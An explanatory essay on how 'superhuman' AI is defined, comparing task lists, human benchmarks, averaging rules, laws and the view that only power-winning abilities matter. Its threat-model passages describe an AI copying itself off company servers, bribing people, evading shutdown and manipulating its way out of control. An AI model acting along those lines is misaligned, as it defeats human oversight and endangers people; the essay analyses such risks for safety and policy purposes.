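# Must superhuman AI beat humans at everything, or only at what gains power?

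## What "superhuman" is measured against

A superhuman AI system is one that outperforms humans at some task or set of tasks. Such systems have existed in narrow domains for decades. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero later reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, cite both as narrow superintelligences, of no use outside their games. In the debate about the risks of advanced AI, many researchers worry that a system with superhuman abilities could slip out of human control, and they disagree about which abilities it would need.

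An AI system might plan and hack better than every human organisation, including intelligence services, but write poor novels. Some writers would not call it superhuman until it beat humans at nearly everything. Others would already call it superhuman, because planning and hacking are the sort of skills that win power. Still others doubt that even those skills would win it much power.

This disagreement is partly factual and partly about what "superhuman" means. The word alone doesn't specify which tasks count, which humans the system must beat and by how much, how to combine results on different tasks, or whether speed, cost and the number of copies count as part of ability.

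### Which tasks, and which humans

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) raises two questions about superintelligence, "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?", but leaves detailed answers outside its scope.

The task set used to compare a system with humans can range from a single board game to everything a mind can do. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans "in every possible task". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose tests of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. Hacking and novel-writing are not on the list, but each draws on several of the faculties.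 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes, more radically, dropping the human task list and measuring how quickly a system adapts to important tasks, including tasks outside the human domain. Using this measure still requires someone to decide what the tasks should be important for.

People who agree on a list of tasks can also divide it differently. If novel-writing is one of five tasks, a system that can't do it fails a fifth of the list. If someone splits three of the other tasks, hacking, planning and persuasion, into a hundred smaller skills each, the same failure is less than 1% of the list.

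Whether an AI is superhuman depends as much on which humans it is compared with as on which tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while Genewein and colleagues use the median person. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report the percentage of that sample a system outperforms. They concede that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. A sample of a thousand adults may well include no professional hackers, so a system could outperform everyone in it at hacking and still be much worse than a professional.

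Artificial superintelligence (ASI), in the common broad sense, is a system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The humans it has to beat are usually either the best individual or the best organised group. Genewein and colleagues use a very demanding group standard. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without such a cut-off, they could use AI themselves, and the standard would rise with every new model.

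*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model that shows how far a group can outperform its individual members. A coder in the model has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The model scores the competence of a person or team by the harmonic mean of its average skills, which a weakness in either skill pulls down. Alone, the coder and the writer each score 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Together, they average 5 on both skills, so the team scores 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both scores 3, which is well above every individual human in the model but below the team. The numbers are only illustrative, but the mechanism is ordinary and matters for the question of risk. An AI system that tried to seize control of something important would face companies, police forces and armies, so being able to beat the cleverest single person would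 not be enough.

### How large a lead, at what speed, in how many copies

A chess program that scores 55 points out of 100 against the world champion is superhuman, and so is one that never loses to any person. Most definitions describe the size of the lead with an adverb ("far", "greatly", "vastly"). No machine could ever meet a literal requirement to beat humans at every task, because a careful human can always force a draw at noughts and crosses.

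AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose the best human hacker scores 1 and the median professional 0.7. The gap is 0.3, so an ASI has to lead the best hacker by 0.6 and score 1.6. The model also has a lower milestone for a system that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two readers who agree about everything else could give quite different dates for "superhuman" AI if one means the lower milestone and the other means the higher one.

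A system that only matches an expert in quality can still do a year of the expert's work in under four days if it works a hundred times as fast. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately from their ten faculties, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Genewein and colleagues include it in their bar for ASI. Cost determines who can use an ability and how often. A system that could beat the world's best hackers only at $1 billion a run would be a different sort of worry from one that anybody could rent. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, though they warn that newer models may need much more computing power.

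A human expert is one person, but a developer can run many copies of the same AI model. How much better a thousand copies are than one depends on how well they work together, which Imas and colleagues model with a simple formula. In their example, the team size that maximizes output per member is 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1, where c is the team's average skill at coordination. With c at 0.75, their figure for coders and writers, the best team has six members. At 0.9 it would have sixteen or seventeen. At 1 the formula breaks down, and above 1 every extra member makes the rest more productive, without limit. Imas and colleagues call an AI above 1 "supercooperative". They distinguish it from a "supercompetent" AI, which beats every human at each task but has not passed 1. An AI could be supercooperative without beating every human at each task.

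They also cite evidence that AI agents were still poor at teamwork. In one set of tests from 2025, systems of several language-model agents failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Those results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, and Imas and colleagues treat crossing the line as an open empirical question. Still, a test of a single copy can miss most of what matters in judging whether a system is superhuman.

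### Two systems with invented scores

The remaining question is how to combine the tasks. This matters because AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The two imaginary systems below are scored so that 1 is the level of the best human at each task.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Persuasion | 1.3 | 1.05 |
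| Planning | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| AI research | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| Novel-writing | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| Average | 1.16 | 1.05 |

Only B beats the best human at every task, but A has the higher average and leads B by a wide margin in everything except novels. A safety official told to hold back anything superhuman until its developer adds safeguards would have to decide which system to hold back.

| Rule for "superhuman" | System A | System B | What the official does |
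|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 on every task | Fails | Passes | Releases A, holds B |
| Average above 1 | Passes | Passes | Holds both, A the further over the line |
| Above 1 on the first four tasks | Passes | Passes | Holds both, A the further over the line |
| At least 1.1 on the first four tasks | Passes | Fails | Holds A, releases B |

The top and bottom rows show opposite results for the same two machines. The every-task rule excludes the machine that is better at hacking, persuasion, planning and research because of its prose.

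In this example, the average gives the same order as the four-task rule only because of which tasks are on the list. If we add five more arts at which A also scores 0.6, its average drops to 0.88, below the line, though it hacks exactly as well as before. An average also assumes that the scores share a unit, and it is far from obvious that being 40% better than the best hacker and being 40% worse than the best novelist can be measured in the same unit.

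*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a family of averages that range from the ordinary average to the every-task rule. Each one raises every score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the worst score. B scores 1.05 under all of these, since all its scores are equal. A scores 1.16 on the ordinary average, 1.11 on the geometric mean and 1.052 on the harmonic mean. B ranks first only under very strict rules, which penalize weaknesses even more than the harmonic mean does, and at the extreme A's score falls to 0.6.

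With real scores, the choice of average can change the result much more. Fourati took the scores that *A Definition of AGI* gives to GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, in ten domains of ability. Their ordinary average is 58%, their geometric mean 16% and their harmonic mean 0%. The last two are so low because GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, the long-term storage of new memories. The 16% also depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, and a floor a thousand times higher would have roughly doubled the result. GPT-5 is old by now, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that scores at or near zero in one domain.

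Fourati argues for a strict standard, reasoning that general intelligence means having no crippling weakness. That is a reasonable account of "general". But the official wants to know what the system could do to other people, and a weakness prevents a harmful act only if the act requires the missing skill.

The official could also ignore the word "superhuman" and read the five scores. Burnell and colleagues recommend something similar, a profile across faculties instead of one number. But their percentiles stop at the top of the human sample, so hacking scores of 1.4 and 1.05 could both be reported as "better than everyone we tested".

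### Power, takeover and threat models

The example includes its first four tasks because they might help a system gain power. Power here means control over people, resources or institutions, and power-relevant abilities are those that help an agent gain or keep it. Power is different from intelligence. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, not because he is more intelligent than everyone else. A definition of power has to include votes, money, offices and other people's habits of obedience, which someone may have on their side without unusual skill.

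The outcome that worries many AI safety researchers most is takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument for AI risk and then questions it, describes this outcome in almost the same words, as superhuman systems "taking control over the future from humans". A large accident or a crime committed with AI, such as a system crashing a power grid for a week, could do great harm without being a takeover.

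To work out which abilities a harm requires, one needs a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause the harm, by what steps, and with which abilities. In a simple threat model for takeover, an AI system working inside a company might find a flaw in the company's servers and copy itself to outside computers. It then steals or earns money to rent more machines, persuades or bribes people to do what it cannot do itself, and stays ahead of those trying to shut it down. These steps require hacking, persuasion and planning, but not skills such as novel writing. Skill at AI research would also help if the system tried to improve itself along the way.

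The list of relevant tasks depends on the harm in question. An official worried about the livelihood of novelists would consider B dangerous and A harmless. The four-task rule is therefore only as good as the threat model behind it, which may leave out a step or miss an ability that the steps depend on. The every-task rule has an advantage here because nobody has to guess in advance which abilities matter, but it misses every dangerous system that has a weakness somewhere.

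### The older definitions

The idea of measuring machines against humans on every intellectual task goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage along with the argument that made it famous. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

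Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument relies on only one, designing machines. If the rest of his reasoning holds, a machine that surpassed all engineers at this would set off the same intelligence explosion even if it could not write a poem. Neither of the two imaginary systems would meet his definition, because A does not surpass humans at all intellectual activities and B does not surpass them by a wide margin.

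Most people now borrow their wording from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the definition that Erler and Müller quote, a superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This is looser than Good's version because "virtually" permits an unspecified number of exceptions and "of interest" leaves open whose interest decides. Whether A qualifies therefore depends on whether the reader accepts fiction as one of the exceptions. Bostrom also allowed for narrower, "domain-specific" superintelligences such as the game-playing programs, and the same book lists a few "cognitive superpowers" that bear on strategy.

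Both definitions rest on the idea of intellect. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that discussions of catastrophic risk would go better if people spoke of capabilities or competence instead of intelligence. Listeners tend to connect intelligence with consciousness or human feelings, which a dangerous system need not have, and they can dismiss each new achievement as not *true* intelligence. She also observed that the word makes people think of mathematical skill before political skill, although political skills such as manipulation may be closer to what would let a system overpower humans. People who speak of capabilities have to name them, which makes the set of tasks explicit.

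A drawback of Krakovna's advice is that people who see a list of separate capabilities may ask why developers do not simply leave out the dangerous ones. She accepts that a system could acquire long-term planning, scientific skill, manipulation and deception separately, but expects them to develop together, probably all increasing with scale.

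## The view that superhuman means better at nearly everything

Any list of dangerous capabilities is likely to leave something out. In 1935, nobody listing the skills that win power would have thought of hacking into computers, and today's lists presumably have similar gaps. The broad definition, under which a system is superhuman only if it beats humans at virtually every cognitive task, appeals to people partly because they don't have to guess which capabilities are dangerous.

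### The case for breadth

Suppose an AI system is better than every human at hacking, persuasion, planning and AI research, and it tries to seize control of something important. Its opponents will keep looking for other things it does badly. A bank clerk may notice that the companies it has set up make no commercial sense, or a border guard may question one of its human helpers about the town he claims to come from. To get past them, the system also has to know what an ordinary small business buys each month and what people in that town complain about. If it beats humans at virtually everything, its opponents will find very few weaknesses.

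A broad standard also lets people with different worries agree that a system is superhuman. Someone who fears hackers and someone who worries about novelists' livelihoods would both call a system superhuman if it beat humans at hacking and at writing novels, and they wouldn't first have to settle whose worry matters more. If the standard covered only hacking and three related skills, the person worried about novelists would learn nothing from the result.

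Genewein and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, set one of the most demanding standards. They define ASI as having superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which rules out AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They compare ASI with tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem, a group they liken to an entire research field or a large corporation. AlphaFold does one job within such a field, whereas an ASI could take over all of it, including deciding which proteins are worth studying and noticing when a result looks wrong.

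The comparison is with a group of humans partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, which makes it hard to say what one individual is. The group is judged by its best method, so if one brilliant member would do better alone than in a committee, the ASI has to beat that member.

Genewein and colleagues also considered an even higher bar, under which a system is an ASI once help from a large group of humans no longer improves its results. They rejected it, partly because humans who use AI to extend their abilities might keep improving those results long after the system had surpassed unaided experts. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken belief that such a system no longer needs humans. Even if it needed no help with its thinking, they argued, it would need humans to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

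In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rate a system's performance separately from its breadth. Performance has five levels ("emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman"), and breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow. They call a system ASI if it is both superhuman and general, meaning that it outperforms all humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its hacking with that of hackers. This avoids the problem that a sample of ordinary adults might include no professionals.

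Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, offers a reason why a system without breadth would be safe in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is highly capable, but it has little generality and no autonomy. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot can answer questions on any subject, but it has little autonomy because it waits for the next question. A person has to supply what each system lacks, which gives that person some control. A system with all three could replace the person.

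In Aguirre's argument, breadth matters in practice because a narrow system stops when a plan runs into a problem outside its field, whereas a general one can look for another way. But a system that can handle nearly any obstacle to a plan may still write poor novels, as the imaginary System A does. His reasoning supports requiring considerable breadth, though requiring superiority at virtually every task goes beyond it.

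### Averaging over every possible task

The broad view would be on firmer ground if someone could define intelligence without choosing any tasks at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and Genewein and colleagues, who include both of them, use the resulting score as theoretical backing for their idea of ASI. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

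Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything it has seen so far. An environment μ is a program that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Chess against a particular opponent is one environment, and running a simulated company is another. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle run, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

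The remaining term is the weight, which depends on K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent gains as much from succeeding in one environment of the first kind as from succeeding in 1,024 of the second.

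This measure is attractive because nobody has to list the tasks. E includes every task that a computer could simulate and score, even those nobody has thought of. But no one can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the measure literally.

The weights are also strange if the aim is to find out what a system could do to people. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could simulate a bank's computer network, though a real one would have to be far longer. Breaking into that bank would have a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so an agent could fail at it completely with no visible effect on its score.

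A further difficulty with K is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the technical version, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose there are just two tasks, hacking and novel-writing, and two agents. One scores 0.9 at hacking and 0.1 at novels, and the other has the reverse. If the hacking task takes 2 bits to write and the novel task takes 4, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16. The hacker's total is 0.9/4 + 0.1/16 = 0.231, and the novelist's is 0.1/4 + 0.9/16 = 0.081. In a language where the novel task takes 2 bits and the hacking task takes 4, the totals swap even though the agents are the same.

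Mathematicians often ignore this dependence because a program called an interpreter can translate between two languages, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. That difference matters little when K is used by itself, but the Legg-Hutter score uses K as an exponent, so an interpreter of just 100 bits could change a task's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that presses the same button forever, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The button-presser scores well if the machine's shortest programs describe a world that permanently cuts off all reward as soon as the agent presses anything else, because that world gets nearly all the weight and pressing the button is the best policy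 in it. They also showed that AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

A defender of the formula could fairly reply that these languages are contrived and that a sensible person would use an ordinary one. The theorem doesn't show that every choice is equally good. But calling a language ordinary amounts to deciding which tasks should count as simple, and so which should carry the most weight. The formula still depends on a choice of task set, though few people would think to look for that choice in the language.

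Dropping the weights and requiring the system to win in every environment doesn't work either. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what the first one does and punishes what the second one does. For example, in an environment that rewards only certain mistakes at cards, a superintelligence that plays well would lose to a person who makes those mistakes.

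A workable broad definition must therefore cover only tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues limit theirs with a phrase about human interest, and they also discuss restricting the formal score to tasks "of current and future human interest." This requires guessing what people will care about, but that is a much smaller guess than choosing four skills that win power. A broad definition still makes assumptions, but it makes fewer of them.

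### If intelligence has many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human can do, but people don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than humans.

Kelly is right that when each of two minds is better at something, any overall ranking needs weights, and people can disagree about the weights. But no weights are needed when one mind is better on every dimension. A car that is faster, safer, cheaper and more comfortable than another is the better car for any buyer who cares about those four things. This supports the broad view, because a strict rule requiring superiority at every relevant task is the only rule that avoids Kelly's objection. The defense is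 weaker if the definition requires superiority at only "virtually every" task, since someone then has to decide whether novel-writing, say, is a minor exception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the same objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website for their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that it may be hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels. But they find it silly to insist that the siblings are equally smart if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand.

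The reply rebuts the claim that no comparison is ever possible. But a count of skills depends on how they are divided up. If two thousand kinds of sums each counted as a skill, together they would outweigh "running a country". Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that most real cases aren't like this because skills overlap, which is an empirical claim about minds.

Their book is about the practical effects of AI. For that purpose, they write, it is enough that AIs are getting better at an ever wider range of skills and will eventually surpass humans at "skills of immense practical importance". So in the end they don't rely on the count, and an AI might do everything they fear while remaining worse than humans at skills of no practical importance. Their answer to Kelly is convincing partly because it no longer requires AI to be better than humans at nearly everything.

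### Specialists against generalists

Other critics accept that minds can be compared but deny that generality is worth aiming for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and three colleagues, begins by claiming that humans themselves are not general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they overlook how bad they are at everything else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary chess program, and people call him good because other humans are worse.

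Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, but their dispute hardly affects the meaning of "superhuman", because a system can beat humans at everything humans do whether or not that range counts as "general".

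The paper's argument for specialists is more relevant. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best for every problem, and adds that a system with finite energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. A machine that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a protein specialist at predicting structures. If the same is true of every task, a system that leads at everything might never exist, and the most dangerous systems might be specialists, which a definition that requires breadth would exclude.

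The theorem is weaker evidence here than it may seem, because it covers all possible problems, including endlessly many with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks humans care about have a lot in common. According to the paper, training on several tasks can help when they share a structure, and it does harm when they compete for the same capacity. Developers also don't have to choose between general and specialized systems. The paper describes models that send each query to a specialized part of themselves, and it recommends combining specialists into larger systems. If such a combination beat humans at virtually everything, Genewein and colleagues would count it as an ASI, even if its parts were specialized.

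The paper replaces AGI with a concept broader than its title suggests. A Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also at useful tasks that humans can't do. The range is as wide as in the broad definition, but the system only has to be able to learn the tasks, not master them all at once. A system that is mediocre at hacking but could outperform every human hacker after three days of practice would fail a test of present skills on Monday and could pass it on Thursday. For someone worried about safety, that is a good reason to measure speed of learning. It also favours the broad view, because a list of what a system can do now may soon be out of date. However, the paper sets no minimum speed, so a system that needed thirty years to learn hacking would seem to qualify too.

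### What laws and public statements say

People who want to restrict superintelligence have to define it, and their definitions differ a lot. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual wording of the broad definition. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that over 133,000 people have signed the statement.

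The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower bar for breadth but adds other conditions. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed humans across most domains, can work on its own for long periods towards broad objectives, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. This definition is close to Aguirre's combination of properties. The bill also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all of these features. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, but it would not ban superintelligence. It identifies those systems by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

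In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a draft international agreement that defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it beats humans at other things. No government could safely test for this ability, so the draft would instead limit computing power by prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations.

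In the United States, "Super Intelligence" now has an official meaning that doesn't require superhuman ability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the new term for now means whatever the existing statute means by artificial intelligence. That statute, 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It doesn't mention any human level that the machine has to reach, so a spam filter would plausibly qualify.

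Trump explained the new name by saying that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful," MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a proper federal definition that reflects the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. A definition tied to the frontier would change every time a company released a better model. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem with their 2010 cut-off.

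The 60 days ended in late November. No proposed definition seems to have been made public by early December 2026, though the White House may have one, since the order does not specify whether the proposal will be published. Only Congress can change the statute, as Arnold & Porter points out, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Use of the term may still spread. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make it mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), although neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details. Any future American law against superintelligence would have to define the word clearly enough to exclude ordinary AI such as spam filters.

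The imaginary System A, the superhuman hacker and planner that writes poor novels, would fare differently under each text.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Does System A count? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Only if novels are a permitted exception |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Matches or exceeds humans across most domains, works autonomously, and could modify itself to escape control | Broad enough, but the other conditions also have to hold |
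| MIRI draft agreement | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Depends on what it could do, and novels are irrelevant |
| Executive Order 14434 | Anything the statute calls AI | Yes, as would much weaker systems |

### Would a ban framed by breadth come in time?

A ban on AI that beats humans at everything can't apply earlier than a ban on AI that beats them at only some of those tasks, provided both use the same comparison group and the same margin. A system that beats humans at a thousand tasks also beats them at any four of those tasks, but a system that beats them at the four may fail some of the rest. In practice, the ban that requires superiority at everything will probably apply later.

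The argument that short lists leave things out is weaker when the list is meant to give a warning, because a missing skill makes the alarm early. Suppose that a takeover requires hacking, persuasion, planning and a fourth skill that nobody has thought of. An official who tests only the first three will call a system superhuman before it can take over. The broad definition removes such false alarms, but it means waiting for skills that a takeover may not need. It therefore suits someone who wants to be certain that a system deserves to be called superhuman much better than someone who wants a warning.

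How much worse depends on how long the wait is. If the last few abilities arrive within weeks of the dangerous ones, or if a takeover requires nearly every ability, the delay hardly matters. Current systems suggest that some worrying skills arrive well before AI is better at nearly everything. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could give a user with limited access much wider control of a machine. The AI also confirmed the flaws and drafted repairs, so this was defensive work, and it falls far short of a takeover. But attackers want to find the same flaws, and the systems that found them do not beat large groups of experts at virtually everything.

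Another problem with a ban on *developing* superintelligence is that developers learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or at least partly trained it. By the time anyone can show that a model beats all humans at essentially all tasks, the banned system already exists. Proving it could also take a while. Comparing a model with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years is a vivid illustration, but no regulator could run that comparison.

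Supporters of the Statement could reply that its definition describes the kind of system they want to prevent, and that legislators can decide how far short of it companies must stop. A broad definition also has political advantages. A ban on systems that outperform everyone at everything would leave AlphaFold and most commercial software alone, so people who like those products can still sign. A ban on superhuman hacking or planning would affect products that companies already sell, and would meet more resistance.

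Legislators would then need a limit that they can check before training is complete, and the obvious candidate is a limit on computing power. The largest models of 2023 already used well over MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, so it would apply long before any system met the broad definition. It would also stop much harmless work. A fixed limit also gets weaker with time, because training becomes more efficient. One of the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations in five years would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today, unless the agreement lowered the limit or slowed research into training efficiency. MIRI's draft would also restrict some of that research.

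## The view that only the abilities that win power matter

Under MIRI's definition, a system able to destroy humanity is a superintelligence even if it writes novels badly. Many other writers on AI risk use a similar standard, comparing AI with humans only on the abilities it would need to defeat them.

### A contest for control

In a takeover, the argument goes, AI systems and humans pursue conflicting goals, and the humans lose. Only some abilities affect the outcome of that contest. A poor prose style, for example, wouldn't stop an AI system from emptying a bank account. A system that beats humans at the abilities that decide the contest will win it, however badly it does other things. The imaginary System A, which writes poor novels, is therefore superhuman in the only sense that matters to someone worried about takeover.

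On this view, an ability that AI lacks is reassuring only if AI would need it to gain power. AI may have no emotions and no true understanding of language, as people often point out, but it's not obvious why a struggle for power would require either. DeepMind's AlphaStar presumably had neither when it reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. A lack of memory would be more reassuring, because a plan that takes years needs some record of its earlier steps. A system that forgot everything at the end of each day and had no way to keep notes would be much less of a threat.

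Humans who win power also lack some abilities. Genghis Khan, for example, probably couldn't read. The essay *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* makes the related point that no human is "human-level" if the term means being the best at everything.

The shakiest part of the argument is the claim that an AI's weaknesses in other areas protect nobody. Go programs have beaten the best professionals since 2016. But in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest programs by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, which the program failed to detect. Researchers had found this weakness using another program built to search for one. Until then, it seemed safe to assume that a program able to beat every professional had no such weakness, or none that mattered. The test is sound, but applying it requires knowing what the threat depends on when opponents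 are looking for a way to win. But Pelrine could lose as many games as he liked while he practised, whereas people might get only one attempt to stop a takeover.

### Strategically superhuman agents

In early 2025, the user benwr gave the view a name in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Benwr argues that terms such as AGI and superintelligence are deliberately neutral about which abilities matter, so they are poor at identifying the point after which humanity can't recover control. Benwr proposes watching for strategically superhuman agents, which are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Humans with the relevant skills tend to be world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

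The post describes strategic skill as a broad family of skills that depends on the circumstances and at present includes at least three abilities. First, an agent has to model and predict the world in some broad domain, above all people, individually and in groups. Second, it needs social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions. Third, it has to make robust plans and gather resources over years, adapting the plans smoothly as circumstances change.

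Physically solving a Rubik's Cube is benwr's example of an ability that doesn't matter. An AI system may be worse at this than humans, but if it ever needs a solved cube, it can pay or persuade a human to solve it. The example is more convincing for cheap and common skills than for rare ones, since a system can't easily hire someone to do its long-term planning without revealing the plan to that person.

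This standard is demanding because it compares the AI with the best groups. An agent that could outmanoeuvre any single politician but not a well-run political party would fall short. benwr still thinks an AI could meet the standard before AGI, on most definitions of AGI, because beating humans in every domain also requires many irrelevant abilities, some of which may be harder for AI than strategy. benwr doesn't rule out the reverse order but doesn't find it likely. A system could get very good at AI research and improve itself quickly without becoming good at strategy, because it would have little time to interact with real people and would have to learn about them mostly from old records.

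The post also predicts that AI agents won't pose existential risks until some match humans at strategy, but probably will soon after. From then on, avoiding disaster requires either that the agents' goals be compatible with human interests, or that people understand increasingly accurately what the agents can do and enforce limits on it. If someone creates such an agent when neither condition is met, benwr would consider humanity to have lost that day, although people might live on for a while, "more like pawns than players".

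### Four lists of what a system would need

Other writers list different abilities, and the differences matter because a safety official who tests for the wrong ones will miss dangerous systems.

Bostrom's book has the longest list of these abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes the six "cognitive superpowers" in his sixth chapter and how an AI seeking control could use them. It could use intelligence amplification to improve itself, strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to win support and talk its way out of human control. It could also use hacking to steal hardware and money, technology research to create weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity to pay for the rest. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of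 global civilization.

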